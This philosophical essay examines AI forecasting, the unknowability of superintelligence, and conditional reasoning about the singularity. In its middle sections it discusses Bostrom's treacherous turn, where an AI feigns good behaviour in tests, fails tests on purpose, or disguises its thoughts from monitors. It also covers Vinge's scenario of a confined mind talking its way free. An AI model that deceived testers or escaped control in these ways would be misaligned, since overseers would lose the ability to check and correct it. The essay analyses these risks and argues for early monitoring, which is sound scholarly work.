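Forecasts of AI used to be very poor. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts and non-experts alike most often said it was fifteen to twenty-five years away. The experts contradicted each other, and their predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed. Armstrong and Sotala saw little reason to expect better, partly because someone who predicts an event twenty years ahead gets no feedback to learn from.

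Forecasters now get feedback within months, and some have learned that they were too cautious. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, abandoned one of her forecasts after less than two months. In January, her middle estimate was that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. A new model soon reached about 12 hours, up from five, although the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR had too few sufficiently difficult tasks.

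That measurement problem has continued. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. This would make an intelligence explosion difficult to track as it develops, because the measurements become less precise as the models become more capable.

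The AI Futures Project, best known for its "AI 2027" scenario, has also changed its forecasts quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). They acknowledged that nobody knew how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace the engineers, or whether any length would be enough.

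In the week after METR's report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group now also gave AI a 35–65% chance of beating top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They said their modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

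The forecasters were right to respond to important new evidence. But their forecast depends heavily on METR's estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, so it is not independent evidence. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause of the speed-up, the forecasters had much less reason to move the date.

### Whether a good record carries over

Someone who correctly predicted benchmark scores and revenue deserves more trust about next year's figures, but it is less clear how much that record supports their claims about a singularity.

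Revenue is a particularly indirect measure of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reported that the revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Total revenue can accelerate like this even if no company speeds up, because the faster-growing company becomes a larger share of the total. Todd noted that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. If two companies each earn $1 billion, and one grows threefold a year and the other tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.5-fold in the first year and 8.4-fold in the second.

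Forecasters such as Cotra and Kokotajlo have been too cautious, which is some reason to expect fast progress in the next year or two. It is much weaker evidence about where progress will end, because progress can exceed forecasts for years and then level off.

The only forecasts about superintelligence that can be checked are those that have already failed. A forecaster can build a record on smaller questions that lead towards it, such as whether AI will soon invent a training method without help. Success on those would be better evidence that the forecaster can predict superintelligence than success at predicting revenue, although the last steps would still be unlike anything in the record.

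### Why people with the same data disagree

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disputes about whether AI will transform society are mainly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes history. They call the two sides transformationalists and sceptics, each with a strong and a weak form. A strong transformationalist thinks a radical transformation is inevitable, while a weak one thinks it is likely. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what period predictions should cover, and what path technology follows in the long run.

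How people read a trend depends largely on their answer to the last question. Kurzweil accepts that each technology eventually levels off in an S-curve, but he thinks another then takes over and grows faster still, so progress as a whole continues to accelerate. Someone who shares this view will see reasoning models as the latest in a series of such curves and treat any slowdown as a pause before the next one. A sceptic may see in the same graph a single successful method that will level off like the others. The graph cannot show which of them is right, because it only covers progress to date.

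Fisher and Severini also think that believing in a transformation can help bring it about. Vinge argued that nobody would hold back from building superintelligence because there was so much to gain from being first. Fisher and Severini call this a "competition explosion" and want to add it to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. If they are right, a forecast that AI will take over research in 2027 may lead companies to spend more on making it happen.

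Their account explains the disagreement between the broad camps better than the disagreement among experts who study the numbers. When they published it in January 2025, there was much less to measure. METR's report has since changed the minds of people who had studied the subject for years, so those people probably didn't disagree only about the nature of history. Davidson and the AI Futures Project both take an intelligence explosion seriously, but when they responded to the same report within days of each other, Davidson was less convinced that one was coming. His main doubt was whether research would run short of computing power for experiments. A laboratory could investigate that by giving its AI researchers much less computing power for a few months and measuring how much their progress slowed.

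## What can be known about minds that exceed ours

An accurate forecast of when superintelligence will arrive would not tell us what it would do. Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may make possible, used to place the unknowable millions of years ahead. Vinge reported that by 1993 they felt "an opaque wall across the future" close ahead. If nobody can predict what lies beyond it, both hopes and fears about superintelligence are guesswork.

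### The comparison with a black hole

Eden compares the break in history that a singularity would bring to a black hole's event horizon. No light can escape from inside the horizon, so nobody outside can see what happens there. Eden thinks we similarly cannot understand or foresee what may follow a singularity.

Comparing a superintelligence to the inside of a black hole doesn't show that people could know nothing about it. Astronomers can measure a black hole's mass from the orbits of nearby stars, and physicists can calculate much of what would happen to an astronaut who fell in, even though the horizon stops them from observing the inside. People would also have more to observe with a superintelligence, since it would presumably act on the world around it.

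Hutter considers accelerating software minds incomprehensible, and expects a society of them to look from outside like a black hole watched from a safe distance. Yet he makes substantial claims about them. If the minds make ever better use of a fixed amount of matter, outsiders can watch and perhaps monitor some coarse statistical properties. If the minds turn more and more matter into computers, outsiders will have to compete with them for resources and will probably have to flee.

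Vinge later said he had liked the word "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity, where it marks the point at which a simple model breaks down and physicists need a more complicated description. This leaves open whether people could find that description.

Some of Vinge's readers preferred the word "horizon", because a horizon recedes as you approach it. Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see the change that way. He kept "singularity" partly because he doubted that they would still be the same person, and he compared the change to an embryo's development into a child. So what follows the singularity may be unknowable only to people who stay as they are.

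### A strong reading and a weak one

On the strong reading of Vinge's claim, nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would want or do. On the weak reading, nobody can predict its particular actions, but people may know other things about it.

Vinge's 1993 paper supports both the strong and the weak reading. He wrote that at the singularity "our models must be discarded", which sounds like the strong reading. But he also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman mind locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Given years, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set you free. Vinge predicted the escape without predicting the method, which is possible only on the weak reading.

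For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea, and 13 did. They objected most often to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas he was used to critics who doubted that a machine could equal a human mind. Vinge defended a "mild form" of the claim, that progress in a superhuman world would be harder to understand than progress in the past. He still leaned towards the strong version by intuition, but admitted that he had no "killer argument" for it and that a more level-headed view had come to seem increasingly plausible. Hanson was then mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally, though he noted that Vinge still liked to use the word.

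Vinge also suggested that we might understand superhuman minds about as well as a goldfish understands us. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly about anything. He argued that a creature that can think abstractly might understand a higher mind in general terms, though perhaps slowly. This seems right, though limited. Even animals can make some useful predictions about us. A dog may know when its owner will come home from work without knowing what he does there.

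Vinge described a kind of superhuman mind that is fairly easy to imagine. Its conscious part might be little deeper than a person's, but it would have extraordinarily good intuition because it could coordinate vast amounts of information unconsciously. People already rely on unconscious mental processes, so this mind would differ from ours only in degree. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be like this, but the possibility makes it harder to insist that every such mind must be beyond our understanding.

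### The novice and the grandmaster

A chess novice who plays a grandmaster can't predict the grandmaster's moves but can predict the result. Under the Elo rating system, a gap of 1,600 points gives the weaker player an expected score of about one in ten thousand.

The novice can't predict the moves because of the difference in skill. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that if you knew exactly where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making the same moves. So its programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves unaided. As they became surer of its strength, they became surer that it would win, even though they were less sure of its next move.

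A thought experiment from this literature shows that knowing which move an opponent will make is separate from knowing who is likely to win. Suppose Deep Blue has twenty legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. Suppose a second program picks one of the twenty at random. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a good chance against the other. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they lead to a win, but the probabilities for its next move don't include that information.

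The chess example therefore counts against the strong reading, but it makes several assumptions.

The first assumption is that the gap in skill is large. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by only 3.5 to 2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*, and a spectator who knew how strong both players were could not have been sure who would win. A superintelligence would by definition be far ahead of any person, so this assumption is probably safe.

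The example also assumes that the novice knows what the grandmaster wants. If a grandmaster lets her young son win, the usual prediction that she will win is wrong, even though her skill is the same. People might not know what a superintelligence wants. Its designers would have tried to give it certain goals, but might have failed without noticing.

Chess has fixed rules and only three possible results. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a chess program might do on the board but knows that it will not upset the board. Nobody has that assurance about a superintelligence in the real world. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the game, but a machine that could get onto the internet might offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

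We may therefore know that a superintelligence would probably get what it wanted, even if we don't know what it wanted or how it would get it. This is much less than the novice knows, but it is enough to make the superintelligence's goals the most important thing to find out.

### Why the strong reading defeats itself

If nobody can know anything about what a superintelligence would do, nobody can know that it would be dangerous or that it would cure diseases. Vinge considered human extinction possible and also imagined a world "filled with benevolent gods", but on the strong reading he had no grounds for taking either outcome more seriously than any other, however strange.

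On the strong reading, we could not anticipate how our present actions would affect the world after a singularity. Nick Bostrom, one of the thirteen commentators, pointed out that we would then have no reason to try to make it go well. Vinge evidently did not accept that consequence, since he wrote that if superhuman minds develop slowly enough for people to influence them, speculating about what they might be like is "a matter of life and death".

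A defender of the strong reading might answer that ignorance is itself a reason for fear, as when you refuse to drink from an unlabelled bottle in a laboratory. But you refuse because you know that many of the liquids in laboratories are poisonous and few are worth drinking. Similarly, someone might argue that people need air, water and a narrow range of temperatures, so a powerful mind that rearranged the world without considering us would probably kill us. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that the mind would be able to rearrange the world and might not care about us, and on the strong reading we cannot know either.

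### God, evil and the treacherous turn

A more limited form of the strong reading is harder to dismiss. Perhaps people can know a good deal about superintelligence in general but can never learn a particular system's aims by watching it. The legal scholar John Danaher, in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), argued that Bostrom came close to this view and that it has awkward consequences. Danaher was sympathetic to worries about AI and wanted to strengthen the case for them, unlike critics who call belief in a singularity a faith.

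His comparison starts with the problem of evil. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe gave the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. Its suffering does not seem necessary for any greater good, so it probably isn't, which is evidence against such a God.

*Sceptical theists* reject the step from "seems unnecessary" to "is probably unnecessary". They say we have no good reason to think the goods and evils we know about are representative of all there are, so God might have a reason we can't understand.

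Critics reply that this doubt undermines other judgments too. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding to death. You should obviously help. But if suffering that looks pointless may serve a greater good that we can't see, then for all a sceptical theist knows, helping the child would prevent that good. Some critics conclude that sceptical theists should be unable to make moral decisions at all. Others say that sceptical theists can no longer tell whether God is lying to them. Sceptical theists have answers to these objections, and Danaher did not try to judge who was right.

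The corresponding argument about AI begins with a sensible proposal, which is to keep a new AI in a closed simulated environment, test it many times, and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom's objection is what he calls the *treacherous turn*. An unfriendly AI that was intelligent enough would realise that it could best achieve its goals by behaving well until people could no longer stop it. Danaher developed the consequences roughly as follows:

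1. A sufficiently intelligent AI with bad aims would behave well in tests, so good behaviour in tests does not show that its aims are good.
2. Such an AI could also fail difficult tests on purpose, so poor results do not show that it is too weak to be dangerous.
3. An AI that is already in use might therefore be hiding both its aims and its abilities. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and Watson, IBM's quiz-playing computer.
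4. So we should treat every AI with "deep and, arguably, paralysing suspicion".

Danaher saw two opposite ways to respond to this conclusion. One is to call it absurd and abandon or revise the idea of the treacherous turn, since engineers rely on tests all the time and the tests have worked reasonably well. He compared Bostrom's doubt to David Hume's argument that past sunrises do not prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, which people rightly ignore in everyday life. The other response is to accept the conclusion, in which case we should be far more worried than Bostrom is, stop all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already begun to deceive us.

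Danaher did not choose between them. He thought the participants in the debate needed to settle how likely a possibility has to be before it should affect what we do.

He also noted that doubt about AI is narrower in scope than doubt about God. Theists believe that God is the ultimate cause of everything, so uncertainty about God's reasons could affect almost any judgement, whereas the treacherous turn affects only what we infer about AI.

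### How far the doubt spreads

Bostrom's claim was about an AI that is both unfriendly and intelligent enough to plan a deception. He did not say that tests are worthless for every system, though Danaher doubted whether any amount of testing would satisfy Bostrom. Bostrom also described a brief period when people might catch such an AI, after it has realised that it should deceive them but before it has hidden this realisation.

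An example with invented numbers shows how much tests can establish. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that an AI is friendly, a 25% chance that it is unfriendly but a clumsy deceiver that gives itself away in half of all tests, and a 25% chance that it is unfriendly and a perfect deceiver. The table shows how likely you should think each possibility is if the AI passes every test.

| Tests passed | Friendly | Clumsy deceiver | Perfect deceiver |
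|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 57% | 14% | 29% |
| 10 | 67% | 0.03% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 67% | practically 0 | 33% |

The first ten tests are good evidence because they almost rule out the clumsy deceiver. The next 990 add almost nothing. Bostrom is right that tests of this kind can't remove the last third of the doubt, but good behaviour can still be evidence.

The remaining doubt also depends on how likely a perfect deceiver was to begin with. In 2015, nobody had reason to think that a quiz-playing computer could plan a long deception. If the chance was one in a million, twenty clean tests would have left almost no doubt. The third step of Danaher's argument is therefore the weakest. It may be reasonable to suspect a highly capable system of hiding its abilities, but it doesn't follow that we should suspect much simpler systems of the same thing.

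The comparison with Hume is not quite fair to Bostrom either. Bostrom gives a reason to distrust the tests, which is that the system may know about them and want to pass, whereas Hume gave no particular reason to expect that the sun would fail to rise. For the same reason, we trust an employee's behaviour less if he knows the boss is watching.

This kind of doubt has become a practical matter because current AI models often suspect that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. This suspicion doesn't mean that a model has bad aims. But the possibility that a machine might behave differently when tested no longer seems so outlandish that an argument can be rejected for implying it.

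Danaher suspected that scepticism might be more reasonable about an AI than about God, because everything in the world would be evidence of its creator's intentions, while an AI in a box gives us very little evidence. But people can run the same test on a thousand copies of an AI, look at its internal workings, and study weaker versions that are not yet good at deception, none of which a theologian can do with God. Bostrom warned that a sufficiently intelligent AI might realise that people were monitoring its thoughts and disguise them. That is a good reason to begin monitoring early, while the systems are still too weak to disguise much.

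Some people who take the danger seriously still oppose stopping all AI research because the benefits could be so large. Danaher replied that if we take the treacherous turn seriously, short-term benefits cannot show that an AI is good for us in the long term. He is right that they can't prove it, but they could still be evidence if a dangerous system would have been less likely to provide them. The question again depends on how likely skilled deception is.

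### Claims that remain open to argument

People can argue most confidently about what a superintelligence could not do. AI Impacts gives the example of a pinball bouncing between disks. Each bounce multiplies any uncertainty about the ball's position by about five, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 240 million. Nobody can measure the ball's position more accurately than the width of an atom, and after twelve bounces an error that small becomes as large as the disks. A superintelligence therefore could not predict the thirteenth bounce, although it might change the ball's path by moving the disks. Vinge accepted that even superhuman minds could not achieve some clearly stated goals. These arguments are only as reliable as our physics and mathematics, which a superintelligence might correct.

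People can also reason about how a superintelligence might pursue its goals without knowing what those goals are. Bostrom expects systems with very different final goals to seek some of the same things, such as resources, because these help with almost any goal. A novice who has lost track of the grandmaster's plan can still expect the grandmaster to avoid losing her queen for nothing. But the grandmaster will sometimes sacrifice her queen, and a superintelligence might likewise give up resources for a reason we would not recognise.

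Claims about a particular system's aims are harder to support. The evidence would have to come from how people built the system, how it behaves and what they can find inside it. Some of that evidence may stop accumulating, as it does in the table. This is a reason to doubt claims about a particular machine's aims, but it does not make those aims unknowable in principle.

Claims about a superintelligence's specific inventions are the least promising. Yudkowsky imagines showing a sketch of an air conditioner to someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They might understand a plan to bring in cool water from the river, but they would not recognise the sketch as a solution, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. They could still have correctly predicted that people who knew far more and disliked the heat would have cooler houses.

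## How to reason from "if" without assuming it

Claims about what a superintelligence would do are conditional. "If people build a superintelligence, it will seek resources" could be true even if nobody ever builds one. But it is easy to forget the "if" by the end of a long argument and mistake the supposition for a forecast.

### Nordmann's complaint

In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) thought ethicists were making this mistake about nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. Its enthusiasts hoped for machines controlled by thought, an end to scarcity and even immortality. Nordmann called the mistake "foreshortening the conditional". A writer supposes a technology is possible, draws a consequence that seems to demand attention now, and ends up treating the technology as if it were on its way.

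Nordmann's clearest example is life extension. If people could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was a kind of murder. He accepted that conditional, but he thought it easily turned into the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Nordmann considered ethical attention a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. Deep-brain stimulation, for instance, was already changing patients' moods and deserved more attention than imaginary mind-reading machines. He contrasted the ethical debate about such machines with the debate about global warming. People who hear that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if current trends continue don't debate the ethics of living under water, but ask whether the trends will continue and whether anyone can stop them.

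The condition can also be vague. Nordmann quotes the minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, or about five letters, in 2006. According to the minutes, they might match natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". If the speed kept growing twentyfold every four years, it would reach about 1.4 million bits a minute by 2020, far faster than anyone can talk. If it kept growing by 9.5 bits a year, it would reach only 173 bits a minute, or about 22 letters.

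### The pattern in arguments for a singularity

In his paragraph about the ultraintelligent machine, Good defines the machine and describes what "would" follow from it, then says that it "is" the last invention people need ever make. The change is only grammatical, though it can look like foreshortening. Good estimated separately how likely the machine was, so a reader can reject the estimate and keep the reasoning. Chalmers is more careful still, and writes the "if" into his second and third premises.

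Someone less careful might argue, "If a machine can design a better machine, there will be an intelligence explosion. The resulting superintelligence will control everything we care about, so choosing its values is the most urgent task in the world." The second sentence drops the "if", and the conclusion depends on dropping it. With the "if" restored, the conclusion is that choosing the machine's values will be extremely urgent *if* machines can design better ones and the improvements stay large. That is a good reason for some people to work on the problem, but it doesn't show that nothing else is more urgent.

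Nordmann accused Bostrom of something similar. Bostrom had written in 2006 that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making a big assumption that could turn out to be false, so people should also consider the alternative. Nordmann read this as an inference from "we can't be sure" to "both are equally likely", and compared it with creationists' demand for equal treatment because biologists lack absolute proof. This seems unfair, since Bostrom only asked people to consider the possibility. That possibility has also become much more credible since Nordmann wrote.

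Grba makes a similar complaint, that Bostrom never explains how the first superintelligence would come about. But Bostrom's later book has a chapter on possible routes, so the fair question is whether that chapter is convincing.

### Whether ethicists should stick to what is likely

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that whether a scenario is speculative matters less than he thought. She wanted ethicists to focus on what is most valuable, which depends on the stakes as well as the likelihood. Cost-benefit analysis already supports preparing for very unlikely events if they would be bad enough. She also argued that a ban on speculation would leave scientists without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important ethical work.

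Roache is right that unlikely events can deserve attention, and Chalmers's argument from high stakes relies on the same idea. But the likelihood still matters a great deal. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-billion chance amounts to eight. Few people can tell these chances apart by intuition, so someone who considers only the stakes could justify working on almost any scenario that is terrible enough.

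Her reply also deals mainly with Nordmann's complaint about wasted attention and sets aside his other complaint, that speculation makes remote events seem likelier than they are. Nordmann and Arie Rip later asked for a "reality check" on technological promises before any ethical debate, according to *From Nano to Quantum*. That demand is compatible with Roache's view, because people can check how likely something is and still consider it if it turns out to be unlikely.

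Grunwald took a position between the two. He thought speculation had a place in reflection on future technologies, as long as writers made clear what kind of knowledge it rested on. But he classed such speculation as exploratory philosophy, not applied ethics.

Nordmann did not object to thought experiments. He wrote that philosophers take improbable scenarios seriously enough to learn from them but not seriously enough to believe them. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* gives the example of Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experience you wanted while you floated in a tank. Asking whether you would plug in for life tests whether you value anything besides experience, even if nobody ever builds the machine. Questions about uploading can test our ideas about personal identity in the same way. We can ask whether an upload would be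 you without estimating how likely uploading is, but we need that estimate to decide how much money to spend preparing for it.

### Possible, or merely not ruled out

With climate change in mind, Betz (2010) argued in *What's the worst case?* that when nobody can give a reliable probability, scientists should distinguish between types of possibility. As Curry (2019) summarises his scheme, "possible" means consistent with our relevant background knowledge. A *verified* possibility is one that somebody has shown to be possible, while an *unverified* possibility is one that somebody has described but nobody has shown to be either possible or impossible.

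Suppose you are seating a hundred wedding guests and have a long list of people who refuse to sit together. If you draw up a plan that respects the list, you have shown that one is possible. If you have no plan, but nobody has proved that there can't be one, the possibility is unverified.

People can go wrong with unverified possibilities in two opposite ways. One is to ignore them. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) gives the example of a 2001 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which took its range for future sea levels entirely from climate models. Those models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets, so the range was too narrow. The other mistake is to treat everything that nobody has refuted as a serious prospect, which would leave planners preparing for almost anything.

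The singularity hypothesis combines claims that belong in different parts of Betz's scheme. This is one reasonable way to place them:

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help people build better AI | Verified | It already does |
| People can build a machine with human-level general intelligence | Close to verified | Brains show that nature allows such intelligence, and AI systems already match people at much of what they do |
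| Machines can keep improving their successors until they reach superintelligence | Unverified | Nobody has shown that the gains would stay large, or that they couldn't |
| Intelligence can become infinite in a finite time | Probably ruled out | The time between generations would have to shrink to zero |

The second row depends on a distinction Nordmann also used. Something is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it, but technically possible only if people can build it. A human brain is enough to show physical possibility, but showing technical possibility requires evidence from engineering.

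Finding no conflict between the third claim and known laws doesn't verify the claim, because, as with the seating plan, there may be a conflict we haven't found. Mathematical models don't settle it either. A model in which the returns parameter stays at 1.2 forever will produce an explosion, but Betz warns that a model shows its result to be possible only if all its assumptions are together consistent with what we know. Nobody knows whether returns could stay that high for dozens of generations.

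Calling the third claim unverified doesn't mean it is improbable. Curry notes that unverified possibilities may be the most informative for managing risk. A claim's status can also change, as has happened with claims about human-level AI since Nordmann called it incredible.

### What happens when the "ifs" add up

Each step towards a singularity can be likely when all of them together are not. Anyone who puts numbers on the steps faces this problem, which also arose in discussing the charge of fideism. If each of three steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The figures here are only illustrations.

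| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All of three steps | All of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 60% | 22% | 0.6% |

The calculation works only if each figure is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose you think advanced machine intelligence is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. If it is easy, each of three steps has a 90% chance, and if it is hard, each has a 30% chance. Considered separately, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the three gives 22%. This is too low, because success at the first step would be evidence that machine intelligence is easy to build. The chance of the second step would rise to 75%, and after two successes the chance of the third would be 84%. The correct answer is 0.6 × 0.75 × 0.84, or about 38%.

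Success at the first step can also make the second step less likely. The first machine more intelligent than people, for example, might frighten governments into banning the next one.

A figure such as 38% can easily be mistaken for a measurement. If you can't choose between 60% and 80% for each of three steps, the result could be anywhere from 22% to 51%, so settling on 70% and reporting 34.3% would be misleading. The result also depends on how finely the argument is divided. Splitting one step into four and giving each part 80% lowers that step's probability to 41%, even though nothing in the world has changed.

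Asking experts for probabilities doesn't necessarily help. Betz uses the term "guru fallacy" for relying on expert probabilities without evidence that the experts are good at the particular question. One study of climate experts found that their probabilities were inconsistent. Betz also warns against counting models to get a probability. If nine out of ten models of AI progress predicted an intelligence explosion, that wouldn't make the chance 90%, because the models aren't a random sample of all the reasonable ones.

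### Middle terms between extreme futures

Some writers compare several possible futures instead of assigning probabilities. Harillo Pla does this in a 2026 article in the *RUDN Journal of Philosophy*. He calls the singularity speculative and not yet testable, but asks what it might be like if it happened. By "singularity" he means AI becoming uncontrollable, which need not involve an intelligence explosion.

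He takes twelve scenarios from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, arranges them in six pairs and looks for a middle position in each. In one pair, AI is either a "protector god", which makes people happy while letting them believe they are in control, or an "enslaved god", which people exploit. His middle position is an AI counsellor that neither makes people's decisions nor serves as their slave.

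Betz's work supports the idea that a few extreme scenarios can't represent all the possibilities. Germany's electricity regulator based its grid plans on four scenarios, two of them extreme, but a policy that works in all four could still fail in a fifth. Harillo Pla is therefore right to look beyond the pairs, but adding six more scenarios still leaves out most combinations. If the six pairs were independent and each had three positions, there would be 729. He partly allows for this by suggesting that an AI might treat different people differently, or change its approach over time.

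Being in the middle also does not make a position more likely, and some of his middle positions are not really in the middle. In one pair of extremes, AI either keeps people as if in a zoo or watches them constantly, as in George Orwell's *1984*. His middle position is a world where people keep their freedom and privacy, which is better than both.

His method can show that a list of futures is incomplete and help people notice outcomes they had not considered, but it doesn't show which outcome to expect. He acknowledges that his results are theoretical and involve some speculation.

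### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from an argument for catastrophe. Its premises are that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one of these premises must be false, so each "survival story" denies one of them.

| Premise denied | Survival story | Why people survive |
|---|---|---|
| AI will become extremely powerful | Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles stop progress |
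| AI will become extremely powerful | Ban | People stop the research, perhaps after an accident |
| Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Alignment | The AI's goals don't lead it to do so |
| Extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity | Oversight | People detect and disable dangerous systems |

This makes vague optimism harder, because someone who says everything will be fine has to choose a story and defend it. Anyone who hopes for a technical plateau can use Thorstad's objections to rapid growth, but those objections don't help someone who is relying on a ban. The history of protests against automation is not encouraging for a ban. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the Luddites failed to stop textile machinery, although New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under an old law inspired by worries about automation.

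The method's conditions are also explicit. For example, the chance assigned to alignment is the chance that it would succeed *if* people built extremely powerful AI. To estimate the chance of catastrophe, one multiplies together each story's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each of the four stories had a 20% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had failed, the chance that all four failed would be about 41%.

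Leonard Dung objected that there may be other survival stories, such as one in which friendly AI systems might restrain hostile ones. A fifth story with a 20% chance would reduce the 41% risk to 33%, so a calculation with only four stories gives an upper limit. Cappelen and colleagues accepted this in principle but doubted that the overestimate was large. They compared the calculation to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. Once you have considered illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter, you have probably covered the main reasons for staying away.

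The comparison is not very reassuring, because people have been to many parties but have never seen a superintelligence arrive. Betz describes the related mistake of concluding that something is impossible after refuting only the explanations people have thought of. Still, the basic division into two premises covers every possibility. Dung's new story fits under the second premise, so any gap would be in the list of reasons for rejecting each one.

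The categories also give little information about what survival would be like. Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, suggested that people might survive with permanently low wellbeing. Harillo Pla's zoo would count as survival, which is a good reason to describe scenarios in detail as well as sort them by premise.

### Taking automated research seriously without assuming the rest

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply a similar caution to recursive self-improvement. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and want early warning if it begins to automate AI research, but they don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They also expect society to change only as fast as people and organisations can adapt, even if the technology moves faster.

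Kapoor and colleagues think many heads of AI companies, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume that a superintelligence would remove every obstacle. Others treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to adapt to them. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that the trials are a bottleneck but ask whether better methods and regulation could speed them up.

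Slow institutions are a good reason to doubt that a burst of AI progress would transform everything at once. They are a weaker reason to doubt that the burst will happen, because a company can use AI to improve its own models without waiting for hospitals or courts to change.

To find out how close that is, Kapoor and colleagues want to test AI on open-ended research. Most tests of self-improvement use tasks with answers that are easy to check, and the researchers see a growing gap between AI's performance on these and on messier work. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models. If reviewers began to accept the papers, that would be strong evidence that AI could do such research, but it would not settle whether each generation of AI could improve the next by as much as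 the last did.
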